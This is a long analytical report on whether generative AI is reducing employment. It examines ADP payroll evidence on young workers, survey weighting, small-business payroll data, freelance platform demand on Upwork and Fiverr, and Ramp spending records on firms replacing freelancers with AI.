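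Total employment in ADP's panel rose by 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent rise in national payroll employment. Firms that stay open and keep the same payroll provider for more than five years tend to be doing well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included firms that joined or left ADP, total employment fell by 3.7 percent, so neither version matches national employment growth. But the gap between more and less exposed young workers looked similar in both. The panel's fast growth would distort that gap only if it favored more or less exposed jobs, for example if the successful firms were mostly opening warehouses.

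Changes in the ACS's weights can also distort its measure of employment growth. The Census Bureau weights respondents to match its population estimates, and for 2024 it improved its method of estimating net immigration, which changed the weights. If one respondent represented 100 people in 2022 and a similar one represented 95 in 2024, employment would appear to fall by 5 percent even if the same number of respondents had jobs. The bureau recommends comparing percentages and rates across these years where possible, but employment growth is calculated from totals.

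The change in weights probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Census Bureau says the change mostly affected people who are not the main householder where they live, such as adults living with their parents. These people make up 73 percent of young workers in the least exposed jobs and 62 percent in the most exposed, and the average weight fell more for the least exposed group. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. In education, health and public administration, dropping the weights raises growth in the least exposed jobs by 16 points and roughly halves the contradiction with ADP.

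Even so, weighting leaves most of the overall difference unexplained, and raw counts have no margin of error. Repeating the comparison with later ACS data would be a stronger test, because the gap in ADP's data kept widening after 2024 and reached about 20 points by mid-2026. If the ACS gap has stayed near 2 points, the 19 percent headline figure is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

### Young people without degrees

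A critique from the Economic Innovation Group casts further doubt on the boom in less exposed jobs, although it does not discuss ADP's data. In *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, published in Agglomerations in March 2026, Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag argue that people blame AI for recent graduates' troubles because they look at the wrong statistic.

Unemployment has risen more for recent graduates than for young people without degrees. But the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and over the previous year young adults without degrees had disproportionately stopped looking. Suppose 80 out of 100 young people have jobs and 8 are looking. The unemployment rate is 8 out of 88, or 9 percent. If 4 of the 8 stop looking, the rate drops to 4 out of 84, or 5 percent, even though no one has found a job.

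Ozimek and Goldschlag use the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who are working. This share has fallen for young people with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Leaving out students makes little difference. They conclude that young people in general are falling behind older workers, and that AI replacing graduates cannot explain why. AI might also replace some less skilled jobs, but before ChatGPT's release customer service employed only 2.7 percent of young workers and data entry 0.2 percent, too few to account for the decline among all young people.

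This is hard to reconcile with ADP's data. Few graduates work in the least exposed fifth of occupations, and they make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of them. If jobs there had grown by more than 10 percent in two years, young people without degrees should have been doing better than graduates.

The findings conflict only indirectly, because ADP's records count jobs at particular firms, while Ozimek and Goldschlag measure the share of a population that is working. That share can fall even as the number of jobs rises, if the population grows faster. Two examples also understate how many jobs without a degree requirement are exposed to AI, since bank tellers, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks and file clerks also have relatively high exposure scores.

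One reader of the post raised the more basic objection that a graduate who can't find work as an analyst may take a shop job that would have gone to someone without a degree. That person is then out of work, so AI that first replaces graduates could end up hurting young people of every kind. Ozimek and Goldschlag's figures cannot rule this out, but they show that tracking only graduates or only exposed occupations misses many of the young people in difficulty.

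### What ADP's benchmarking can fix

ADP adjusts its payroll data to match the Quarterly Census for its national jobs report, but the Stanford panel lacks this adjustment. ADP Research calls its client data a "convenience sample". Manufacturers, for example, hold 9 percent of ADP's payroll accounts but make up 3.5 percent of US workplaces.

The adjustment has two steps. First, ADP groups its data by industry, state and employer size and reweights each group to match the census. If small restaurants in Ohio had 1 percent of ADP's workers but 2 percent of the jobs in the census, each worker there would count twice. Second, ADP adjusts for its clients growing faster than other firms, as *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* (Richardson and Decker, 2026) explains. If its small Ohio restaurants grew by 4 percent while all small Ohio restaurants grew by 3 percent, ADP would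 subtract one percentage point from its growth figure.

The census itself can have gaps. In October 2025, ADP noted that an unusual number of census figures by employer size were missing or withheld, so it had to benchmark to broader groups than before.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* says that future versions will use an expanded and reweighted sample, which should reduce the excess of manufacturers and large firms. These changes cannot settle whether young people's jobs in unexposed occupations are booming, because the census has no data on age or occupation. For example, the adjustment might correctly lower total job growth at small Ohio restaurants by one percentage point, but ADP could not tell whether to lower the figure for young cooks or older bookkeepers.

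### Did young workers move to smaller firms?

Very few firms in the Stanford panel have fewer than ten employees, and none opened after January 2021, so young workers could be moving to employers that the panel leaves out. If a large marketing agency stopped hiring junior copywriters and the people it would have hired joined new five-person agencies, the panel would show a loss even though the number of young copywriters had not changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name this as a particular concern. The roughly 41,000 young people missing from the panel could easily find work elsewhere without much effect on national figures.

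Paychex, another payroll processor, specializes in the relevant firms. Its index of employment at businesses with fewer than 50 workers draws on about 350,000 clients, according to Paychex (2026). The index stood at 99.23 in July 2026, almost the same as its average of 99.20 for the first half of the year (Paychex's *Small Business Employment Watch* (2026)). But Paychex breaks the index down by place and industry, not by age or occupation, so the steady total is consistent with young people in exposed jobs either gaining or losing ground.

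Gusto (2026) forecast in spring 2026 that small businesses would hire about 974,000 new graduates, up from 962,000 a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the forecast covers people aged 20 to 24 hired from April to September by firms with up to 49 employees, and that the net number of jobs created for them rose from 60,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2026. An increase of that size could absorb the young people missing from ADP's panel, but it would be far too small if large employers outside the panel had cut back in the same way.

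Gusto's *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses* combines the company's payroll records with the same kind of exposure score as the Stanford study. From January 2023 to November 2025, total employment at small businesses grew by 9.6 percent, but employment in highly exposed occupations grew by only 3.4 percent. Employment in those occupations therefore ended about 6 percent lower than if it had grown at the overall rate (1.034 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 0.94). The same calculation for workers of all ages in ADP's panel gives a gap of about 2 percent, over a slightly longer period and with a different cutoff for high exposure.

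In the exposed occupations, the number of workers aged 22 to 28 fell while the number of older workers rose. If young people in exposed jobs had simply moved from large firms to small ones, Gusto's records should show more of them.

Another Gusto study, of 2,262 customers, had more positive results. Small businesses that adopted AI increased their total headcount by about 7 percent more than others in the first year, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). AI may not have caused the difference, since firms that are already expanding may be readier to try new tools. Even if it did, a firm can grow by hiring experienced people while taking on fewer beginners.

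Gusto's data therefore make it less likely that the decline among young workers is peculiar to ADP's larger clients, but they don't help much in estimating its size. Employment at Gusto's firms also grew far faster than employment nationally, so its comparison group may not represent national employment either. Because both studies use similar exposure scores, any other trait that the high-scoring occupations share could produce the same pattern in both.

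## Does falling demand for freelancers predict losses among employees?

No published study appears to have tested whether employees lose work after demand falls for freelancers in the same occupation. Freelance demand could fall first, because a company that wants to replace labor with AI can order less work from freelancers before it cuts its own staff. Platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr record the drop in orders within days, while payroll records change only when an employer hires someone, dismisses someone or leaves a job empty. Demand for freelance writers and translators fell soon after ChatGPT appeared and was still falling in 2026.

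### Why freelancers might go first

A shop that pays a freelancer $50 for each product description can try a chatbot on the next one. If the result is good enough, the shop stops ordering from the freelancer, without having to dismiss anyone. The economist Xiang Hui says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace." *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also points to freelance platforms' high turnover and light regulation.

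Suppose the shop also employs a marketing assistant who spends a third of her week on product descriptions. A chatbot that writes them frees that time, but doesn't give her employer a whole job to cut. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the economists behind one of the main Upwork studies, adds that employees' contracts are rigid and that their jobs also include email, meetings and dealing with clients. The assistant also knows which supplier exaggerates and which customers complain, and a chatbot doesn't unless someone tells it.

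Whether falling demand for freelancers predicts losses among employees depends heavily on how easily employers can split up jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, cites a theoretical paper on this by Garicano, Li and Wu. AI can take one task and leave a narrower job if the job's tasks are only loosely connected, but the job can survive intact if they depend on one another. A client who posts a freelance project has already separated the task from any job, so falling demand for freelancers doesn't show that employers can separate tasks from their employees' jobs.

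Freelancers' losses might make some employees safer. If a marketing assistant uses AI to write the blog posts that her firm used to buy from freelancers, the firm needs her more. Employees' losses might also raise demand for freelancers, since a firm that lays off its own writers may buy more freelance work for a while.

### Early evidence

The best-known platform studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when AI models were far weaker than they are now. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After the release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, compared with freelancers in less affected fields. Designers and artists had almost the same losses after the image generators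 DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Freelancers with strong track records fared no better than others, and the most successful may have lost the most.

The 2 percent figure probably understates the fall in work, because the formula used to convert job counts into percentages works poorly when most of the counts are zero, and most of the freelancers started no job in a typical month. In the same data, a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth.

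Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who is AI replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients' posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for jobs that need more manual skills. The data covered 1.4 million posts up to July 2023, and posts for writing jobs fell the most, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent, according to a summary of the same research in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). These falls are larger than those Hui and colleagues found, partly because Hui and colleagues could include only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, which left out anyone who had given up and closed an account.

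Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided job posts into 116 groups of skills and used GPT-4o to judge whether ChatGPT could replace each skill, complement it or leave it unaffected. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend. Demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. However, demand for beginners generally fell even where AI complemented the work.

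Demand fell most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. This fits the idea that companies first cut the work that is easiest to cancel, though short jobs may also be simpler and so easier for AI to do.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that in the parts of Upwork exposed to AI, the number of freelancers fell less than demand did, so the average job attracted more bids.

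### How the comparison works

Hui and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the same method as the Danish study of chatbot users, which compares changes in two groups. Suppose the writers on a platform start 40 jobs a month in total, and so do the video editors. A chatbot then eliminates 10 of the writing jobs, and a weak economy eliminates 2 jobs in each group. The writers now start 28 jobs, a fall of 12, and the editors start 38, a fall of 2. Subtracting the editors' fall from the writers' leaves 10, the number of jobs the chatbot eliminated.

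This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends before the chatbot appeared. Hui and colleagues found that their groups did.

The comparison also fails if the chatbot affects the editors. Suppose some of the writers start bidding for video work and win two jobs a month that the original editors would have had. If the researcher keeps everyone in their original group, the writers' total rises by two and the editors' total falls by two. The estimated effect shrinks by four jobs a month, although the chatbot eliminated the same amount of work.

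| Jobs started per month | Writers | Video editors | Estimated effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 40 | 40 | |
| After, nobody switches | 28 | 38 | −10 |
| After, writers win two video jobs | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| After, nobody switches but clients order four more videos | 28 | 42 | −14 |

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research by Yiu and others showing that freelancers responded to generative AI by bidding on fewer jobs and changing which ones they applied for. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, also cites evidence that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming.

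The true effect could be larger or smaller than Hui and colleagues estimate. They regard their estimates as a lower bound because ChatGPT may also have hurt the comparison group, as it would have if writers took other freelancers' work. But the estimates would be too large if clients used the money they saved on writing to buy extra videos, as in the last row of the table. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand did rise for skills that AI complemented or did not directly affect.

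Counting job posts avoids part of this problem, because a writer who starts bidding for video work doesn't change what clients ask for. But counting posts doesn't help if clients themselves switch from writing to video.

### Translation, writing, design and coding in 2026

The most recent academic estimate comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the field most exposed to AI, fell by 7.0 percent relative to a field with no exposure. The gap was 9.6 percent in the final four quarters, so the effect was still growing more than three years later.

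Siddiq and Zhang get that estimate by assuming that the effect grows in proportion to exposure, not by counting translation contracts separately. For a field with a quarter of translation's score, such as accounting, the estimated fall would be about 1.8 percent. They apply these percentages to one plus the number of contracts, which lets them include quarters with no contracts. A translator who used to get two contracts a quarter would therefore lose 7 percent of three, which is 0.21 of a contract, or about 10 percent of their work.

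Fiverr reports translation and writing as one category. In the second quarter of 2026, sales in that category were down more than 24 percent from a year earlier, according to an account of the results by the investment platform Webull.

Chin and colleagues give more detailed figures for the other fields, as shares of all Upwork job posts. The last column shows how much each share grew or shrank.

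| Upwork category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
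| Scripts and utilities | 1.34% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

Demand for freelance writing has fallen steadily. From early 2023 to early 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Demand for illustration has also fallen, but demand for graphic design has barely changed, even though image generators have been available since 2022.

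Coding shows no single trend. Web development lost 1.98 percentage points of all posts, the largest fall of any category, and mobile development gained 2.27, the largest rise. Someone who followed only web development would conclude that demand for freelance programmers was collapsing. (These are shares, so a category can gain share while its number of posts falls.)

A project's size seems to matter as much as its field. CTech (2026) reports that Fiverr's weakness was mainly in basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming. Projects worth more than $1,000 in programming, technology and design were still growing, according to *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

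### What else changes platform data

Upwork's results suggest that AI doing freelancers' work is not the whole explanation. Clients bought $1.02 billion of services through the platform in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Upwork (2026) reported $914 million for the same quarter a year later, a fall of about 10 percent. Work by freelancers with AI skills grew by 55 percent to $112 million, so all other work fell by $146 million, or about 15 percent.

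Upwork had earlier identified about 10 percent of its volume as more exposed to automation, and its chief executive said in mid-2026 that this work was disappearing faster than expected (PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*). Ten percent of $1.02 billion is $102 million, so losing all of that work within a year would still leave more than $40 million of the fall unexplained. Either AI is replacing a wider range of work than Upwork thought, or clients are leaving for other reasons.

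One likely reason is that fewer people find the platforms through search engines. Upwork told investors that AI assistants were disrupting traditional search, and Fiverr is restructuring in response to what its chief executive calls a fundamental upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026). A café owner who once found Fiverr by searching for a logo designer may now ask a chatbot, which recommends a local studio. Fiverr then loses a customer even though a person still designs the logo.

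Platforms also change how they treat their customers. Upwork now pursues larger clients and describes its approach to small and medium-sized businesses as "quality over quantity". If a platform raised its fees on small contracts or ranked cheap jobs lower in its search results, short writing jobs would decline more than long programming projects. The gap would then look like an effect of AI in a difference-in-differences study. Siddiq and Zhang can't rule this out completely, because they don't see the order in which Upwork shows freelancers to clients.

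The shift to bigger projects also makes the number of contracts a poor measure of total work. Upwork's volume per contract rose by 9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since total dollar volume fell by about 10 percent, the number of contracts must have fallen by about 18 percent, almost twice as much.

Work can also move off a platform without disappearing. A client who finds a reliable writer on Upwork may hire her directly next time to avoid the fees. Hui and colleagues couldn't see such work, though they cite a 2017 study that found freelancers rarely use several platforms and clients seldom treat online and offline hiring as interchangeable. That study predates generative AI, and clients may have changed their habits since.

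The freelancers may also live far from the employees whose job losses the data are meant to predict. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) studies online freelancers in Kenya, who compete with freelancers elsewhere for the same projects. If a firm in Texas stops buying articles from a writer in Nairobi, no American loses work. Siddiq and Zhang found that clients in fields exposed to AI were shifting toward cheaper freelancers. An American translator could therefore lose clients to someone abroad who charges half as much and uses AI, and platform data would not show whether an employee could be replaced in the same way.

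AI has also made job posts and applications less informative. Wiles and Horton (2026), whose work Siddiq and Zhang summarize, found that job posts drafted by AI are more generic and contain less information about the job. If AI also makes posts quicker to write, clients may post projects they are less serious about, and the number of posts could hold steady while hiring falls.

Applications are also harder to interpret when freelancers use AI to write them. Research that Siddiq and Zhang cite found that AI makes cover letters from experts and beginners more alike, so clients find it harder to tell them apart. More bids per job, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of tougher competition, could partly be the result of freelancers using ChatGPT to write more of them.

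Finally, the platforms and AI developers publish much of the recent evidence themselves. Chin and colleagues compared 63 types of work and concluded that "there is not a simple substitution pattern". Yet 43 of the 63 changed as substitution would predict, either losing share on Upwork if they were relatively common on ChatGPT or gaining share if they were relatively rare on ChatGPT. If a coin toss had decided each case, about 32 would have fitted. The other 20 did not fit, but the report could as easily have emphasized the 43 that did. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the message that businesses will keep hiring freelancers as they adopt AI.

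Fiverr cut its 2026 forecast in July, predicting that revenue would fall 14 to 17 percent, and attributed "a significant slowdown in overall demand and traffic" to advances in language models, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). A company losing customers may prefer to blame AI rather than its own service or prices. But other companies' records also show falling demand, including those of the card company Ramp, whose clients have been spending less on freelance platforms.

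### Did employees lose work afterwards?

To test whether falling demand for freelancers predicts losses among employees, researchers would need to date the fall in an occupation and then check whether employment in that occupation fell later, and by how much. Existing studies follow either freelancers or employees. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews both kinds of study and notes that their results point in a similar direction, but that doesn't show that one decline came before the other.

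A rough comparison of dates does not show that freelance demand consistently falls before losses appear among employees. Freelance writing and coding posts had fallen sharply by July 2023. In the Stanford payroll study, under the strictest controls, the decline among young workers in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, so freelance data would have given perhaps six months to a year of warning. But Tucker's study of state records found that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, so by that measure freelance data gave no warning.

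Neither employee study looks separately at writers or translators, the freelancers with the clearest losses. Programmers are easier to compare because payroll researchers follow software developers closely. But technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring in 2023, which could have reduced both freelance posts and staff jobs without one decline causing the other.

Denmark is a counterexample, at least over two years. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of AI on average earnings or hours by late 2024 in a group of workers that included journalists and software developers, whose work overlaps with what freelancers sell online. Predicting losses among Danish journalists from the earlier fall in demand for freelance writing would have been wrong, or at least too early.

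Demand on freelance platforms would not have given a warning about customer service. ADP's chief economist says payroll data already show AI's effects there, and people use ChatGPT heavily for this kind of work. Yet customer service and technical support rose from 1.12 to 1.23 percent of Upwork posts between early 2025 and early 2026.

The people affected also differ. Payroll records show losses among workers aged 22 to 25, while experienced employees have done well. On Upwork, Hui and colleagues found that experienced freelancers did at least as badly as others. A government that used the early Upwork results to decide whom to help might have focused on established professionals and overlooked graduates looking for a first job.

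A proper test would have to count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Suppose researchers matched 60 occupations to freelance categories and found that freelance demand had fallen sharply in 20 of them. If employment later fell in 8 of those 20 and in 12 of the other 40, the chance of job losses would be 40 percent after a sharp freelance decline, only 10 percentage points higher than without one. The researchers would also need to check whether freelance data improved on a forecast based on past employment alone. A similar comparison exposed the weakness of Google Flu Trends.

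## Do card and invoice records show firms replacing workers?

Payment records from Ramp, a card and bill-payment company, give some evidence that firms have replaced freelancers with AI, but they do not show firms replacing employees. In January 2026, a Ramp study by Stevens found that firms were cutting their spending on freelance marketplaces while paying AI developers more. In June, a second Ramp study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), found that the firms that spent most on AI per employee had expanded their staff, including beginners.

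Both findings could be true of the same firm if it replaces its freelancers with AI and hires more staff because its sales are growing. But the main estimate in each study is much less certain than it looks.

### How Ramp measures a switch from freelancers to AI

Ramp processes card payments and pays invoices by bank transfer, which accounts for 66 percent of the spending in its data. To find out who received the money, it has to match each payment to a merchant. Card networks attach a category code to every merchant, but the codes cannot reliably identify specific companies. Ramp therefore keeps its own merchant database, built from details provided by payment processors and customers, and matches payments to it where it can.

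Stevens counts payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He includes only firms that bought from a marketplace in both the first and second quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT, and follows them to the third quarter of 2025. His main analysis also leaves out firms whose total spending had fallen below $2,500 by the end. This avoids mistaking a business that closed for one that replaced its freelancers, but it limits the results to firms that survived.

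The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

Freelancers' share of firms' spending can fall even if their sales don't, because total spending may grow. The dollar amount that firms in the sample spent on freelance marketplaces began to decline steadily only around the third quarter of 2024. Job posts for writing and coding on a freelance platform had already dropped sharply by July 2023, so the card records gave no earlier warning than the platform's own data.

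To connect the two trends, Stevens sorts firms into four groups by how much of their spending went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. He expects firms that relied heavily on freelancers to have the most to gain from AI. His regression compares the most exposed group with the least exposed, controlling for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affect all firms in the same quarter.

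By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplace share had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens describes the most exposed firms as those that had spent at least 75 percent of their money on marketplaces. If so, they made less than 1 percent of the sample's total spending, since marketplaces received only 0.66 percent of it. But he also calls the groups quartiles, which are usually four groups of equal size. The ambiguity matters because a 15-point fall would be modest for a firm that started at 75 percent but severe for one that started at 20.

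### Three cents or five?

The study's best-known result is that among the most exposed firms, each $1 drop in freelancer spending went with a $0.03 rise in AI spending. But the two effects it reports, a 0.8-point rise in AI spending and a 15-point fall in freelancer spending, imply about $0.05. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a ratio of $0.03 would require AI spending to have risen by only about 0.45 points.

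Stevens also puts the saving at "20 to 25x", which fits $0.04 to $0.05 better than $0.03, which would mean a 33-fold saving. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the company's summary for general readers, gives both $0.03 and "roughly 25x". Stevens describes the ratio as one effect divided by the other, and estimated its margin of error from 500 random resamples of the data. The paper doesn't explain why the result differs from $0.05.

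| Basis of the calculation | Extra AI spending per $1 less on freelancers |
|---|---|
| Headline estimate for the most exposed firms | $0.03 |
| Saving of "20 to 25x" | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| Reported effects for the same firms (0.8 ÷ 15) | $0.05 |
| Second most exposed group | $0.30 |
| Whole sample, late 2021 to 2025 (2.85 ÷ 0.52) | $5.48 |

These ratios are a poor guide to prices. In the last row, which covers the whole sample, the AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell. Most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers, such as writing code or adding a chatbot to the firm's own product, so the ratio doesn't show that AI costs five times as much as a freelancer.

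The regression has the opposite problem, because it leaves out any increase in AI spending that both groups share. Suppose a heavily exposed firm cuts freelance marketplaces from 80 to 60 percent of its spending and raises AI from zero to 3 percent. A lightly exposed firm cuts marketplaces from 6 to 1 percent and raises AI from zero to 2.2 percent. Subtracting the second firm's changes from the first's gives a 15-point drop in marketplace spending and a 0.8-point rise in AI spending, or $0.05 more on AI for each dollar cut from freelancers. But the first firm cut freelancers by 20 points and raised AI by 3, which is $0.15 for each dollar cut.

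Even a correct ratio of spending would not show how much the same work costs with AI, because it leaves out employees' time. If an employee who earns $30 an hour needs an hour to get a usable article out of ChatGPT, her time costs far more than the AI does. Stevens acknowledges that he also can't observe the cost of running AI systems or of hiring engineers to maintain them. Some of the freelance work may have ended for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a firm that paid a designer for a new website in 2022 may not have needed another one in 2025.

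The ratio is also uncertain because Stevens excluded Google, Microsoft and Meta, since he could not easily separate spending on their AI products from other payments to them. If the most exposed firms' extra spending on those products matched their extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, the ratio would double to about $0.11 and the saving would shrink to about ninefold. If exposed and unexposed firms spent the same share on them, the ratio wouldn't change. The exclusion also means that a firm that moved from ChatGPT to Microsoft's Copilot would appear to have stopped using AI.

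### Why many buyers would have stopped anyway

The way Stevens chose his sample makes some decline likely even without AI. Every firm in it was buying freelance work in early 2022, so the share buying could only fall from there. The sample excludes firms that first tried Upwork in 2023. If 21 percent of a marketplace's remaining customers left each year and never returned, just over half of the original customers would be gone after three years. Even if new customers replaced all of them and the marketplace lost no business, a study that followed only the original customers would find that most had stopped buying.

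Comparing more and less exposed firms doesn't solve this. Some firms were in the most exposed group because they happened to have a large freelance project in the second quarter of 2022, and their share would have dropped once the project ended. The share at the least exposed firms had much less room to fall.

The most exposed firms devoted a significantly larger share of spending to marketplaces in the fourth quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022. This suggests that their share might have kept falling even without ChatGPT. Stevens points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted, but his data begin only in the third quarter of 2021, which leaves little history for judging how fast the share would have fallen anyway. He also counts the third quarter of 2022 as after ChatGPT's release, although it ended two months earlier.

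Firms that had relied most on freelancers began spending heavily on AI earlier than other firms, and went on to devote a larger share of their budget to it. This is harder to explain by ordinary turnover, because finishing a project such as a website gives a firm no reason to buy AI. The most likely alternative explanation is that small online businesses tend to both use freelancers and try new software early. That explanation is less convincing because the platform studies found the largest falls in work that AI does well. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that some of these firms did replace freelancers with AI, though the records can't show how many did or how much they saved.

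A better test would choose firms by their purchases in 2021 and measure the rate at which they stopped buying before ChatGPT was released. If that rate then rose among firms that bought AI, soon after they bought it, the case for substitution would be much stronger.

### The firms that bought the most AI hired more people

For the June study, Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment data to Revelio Labs' estimates of each firm's staff, which are based on online professional profiles. They matched the two by web domain, which gave them a sample of 21,559 US firms observed from January 2021 to February 2026. They defined AI spending more broadly than the January study did, including coding tools, image generators and rented AI chips as well as payments to model developers.

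A firm counts as adopting AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on AI. This excludes firms where an employee only tried a tool once. It also misses free accounts, and AI bundled with office software might not appear as a separate payment. The Census Bureau asks firms directly and gets a different adoption rate, but Ramp's records show when a firm started paying and how much.

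The economists then divided AI spending in the first three months by the number of employees just before adoption. The top third on this measure are the heavy adopters, and the rest are the light adopters.

| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
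| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Estimated effect on headcount | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Estimated effect on entry-level headcount | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

Kharazian and colleagues compare early AI adopters with later ones. A comparison with firms that never adopted would be misleading, because adopters were already growing faster. If one design studio starts buying AI in March 2024 and a similar studio starts in January 2025, the second studio serves as the comparison until the end of 2024. They compare heavy adopters only with future heavy adopters, and light adopters only with future light ones.

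Heavy adopters of AI added staff in several kinds of work that AI can do, with estimated increases of 6.3 percent in customer service, 6.3 percent in entry-level engineering and 10.3 percent in sales. If buying AI were an early sign that a firm was about to cut these jobs, the estimates should have been negative. This is evidence against the simple sequence in which a firm buys AI, drops its freelancers and then shrinks its own staff.

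Firm-level research from before ChatGPT also found that adopters grew. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of such studies, cites Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, who found that US firms that invested in AI grew faster between 2010 and 2018, mainly by developing new products. Aghion and colleagues found higher employment and sales among French adopters in 2018–2020, although the effect was slightly negative where firms used AI for administration.

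### What 10 percent means for a firm with 27 employees

Ten percent of 27 employees is fewer than three people. Across all 1,664 heavy adopters, the estimated gain comes to about 4,500 jobs. The light adopters had about 768,000 employees between them, or nearly 95 percent of everyone who worked at an adopting firm. The study found no clear change there, but its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 4 percent. If light adopters had lost just 1 percent of their jobs, that would be about 7,700 people, more than the heavy adopters gained. (This rough calculation assumes that the estimates apply equally to small and large firms.)

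Because the economists measure intensity as spending per employee, small firms are more likely to count as heavy adopters. A five-person firm that spends the minimum of $100 a month spends $20 per employee, seven times the light adopters' average. A firm with 193 employees would have to spend about $6,500 a month to reach the heavy adopters' average. Multiplying average spending per employee by average size suggests that a typical heavy adopter spent about $900 a month in total and a typical light adopter about $540. The heavy adopters were therefore mostly much smaller firms that spent somewhat more in total.

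These sums are also modest compared with the average in an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report that US firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's heavy adopters were spending about $400 a year per employee, well above the typical firm in the survey but far below the top tenth. The comparison is rough because the survey includes hardware, training and technical support, while Ramp's figure covers only the first three months of payments, after which spending rose.

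*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions whether such low spending could have caused so much hiring. A $34-a-month subscription could plausibly pay for itself many times over if it saved a programmer several hours a week. The estimates imply that it would raise a firm's headcount by more than half, which is harder to believe.

The 10.2 percent figure is the average estimated effect over all the months observed after adoption, up to the 24th. The estimate was 2 percent after three months, about 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two years. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that firms need time to find good uses for AI, and warn that the later estimates are less precise. The later estimates also come from unusual firms. To be observed for 24 months with later adopters still available for comparison, a firm had to adopt AI by about November 2023, and its comparison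 firms had to wait more than two years longer. A business that bought AI within a year of ChatGPT's release probably differed in many ways from one that waited until 2025.

At light adopters, entry-level workers' share of staff fell by 0.52 percentage points, while the share of managers and other senior staff rose by 0.66 points. Both changes are statistically significant, and neither comparison failed any of the checks for earlier differences. At a firm with 193 employees, 0.52 points is only about one entry-level job, and some results will be significant by chance when a study tests dozens of outcomes. But the payroll data on young workers point in the same direction, and light adopters employ nearly all the workers at adopting firms.

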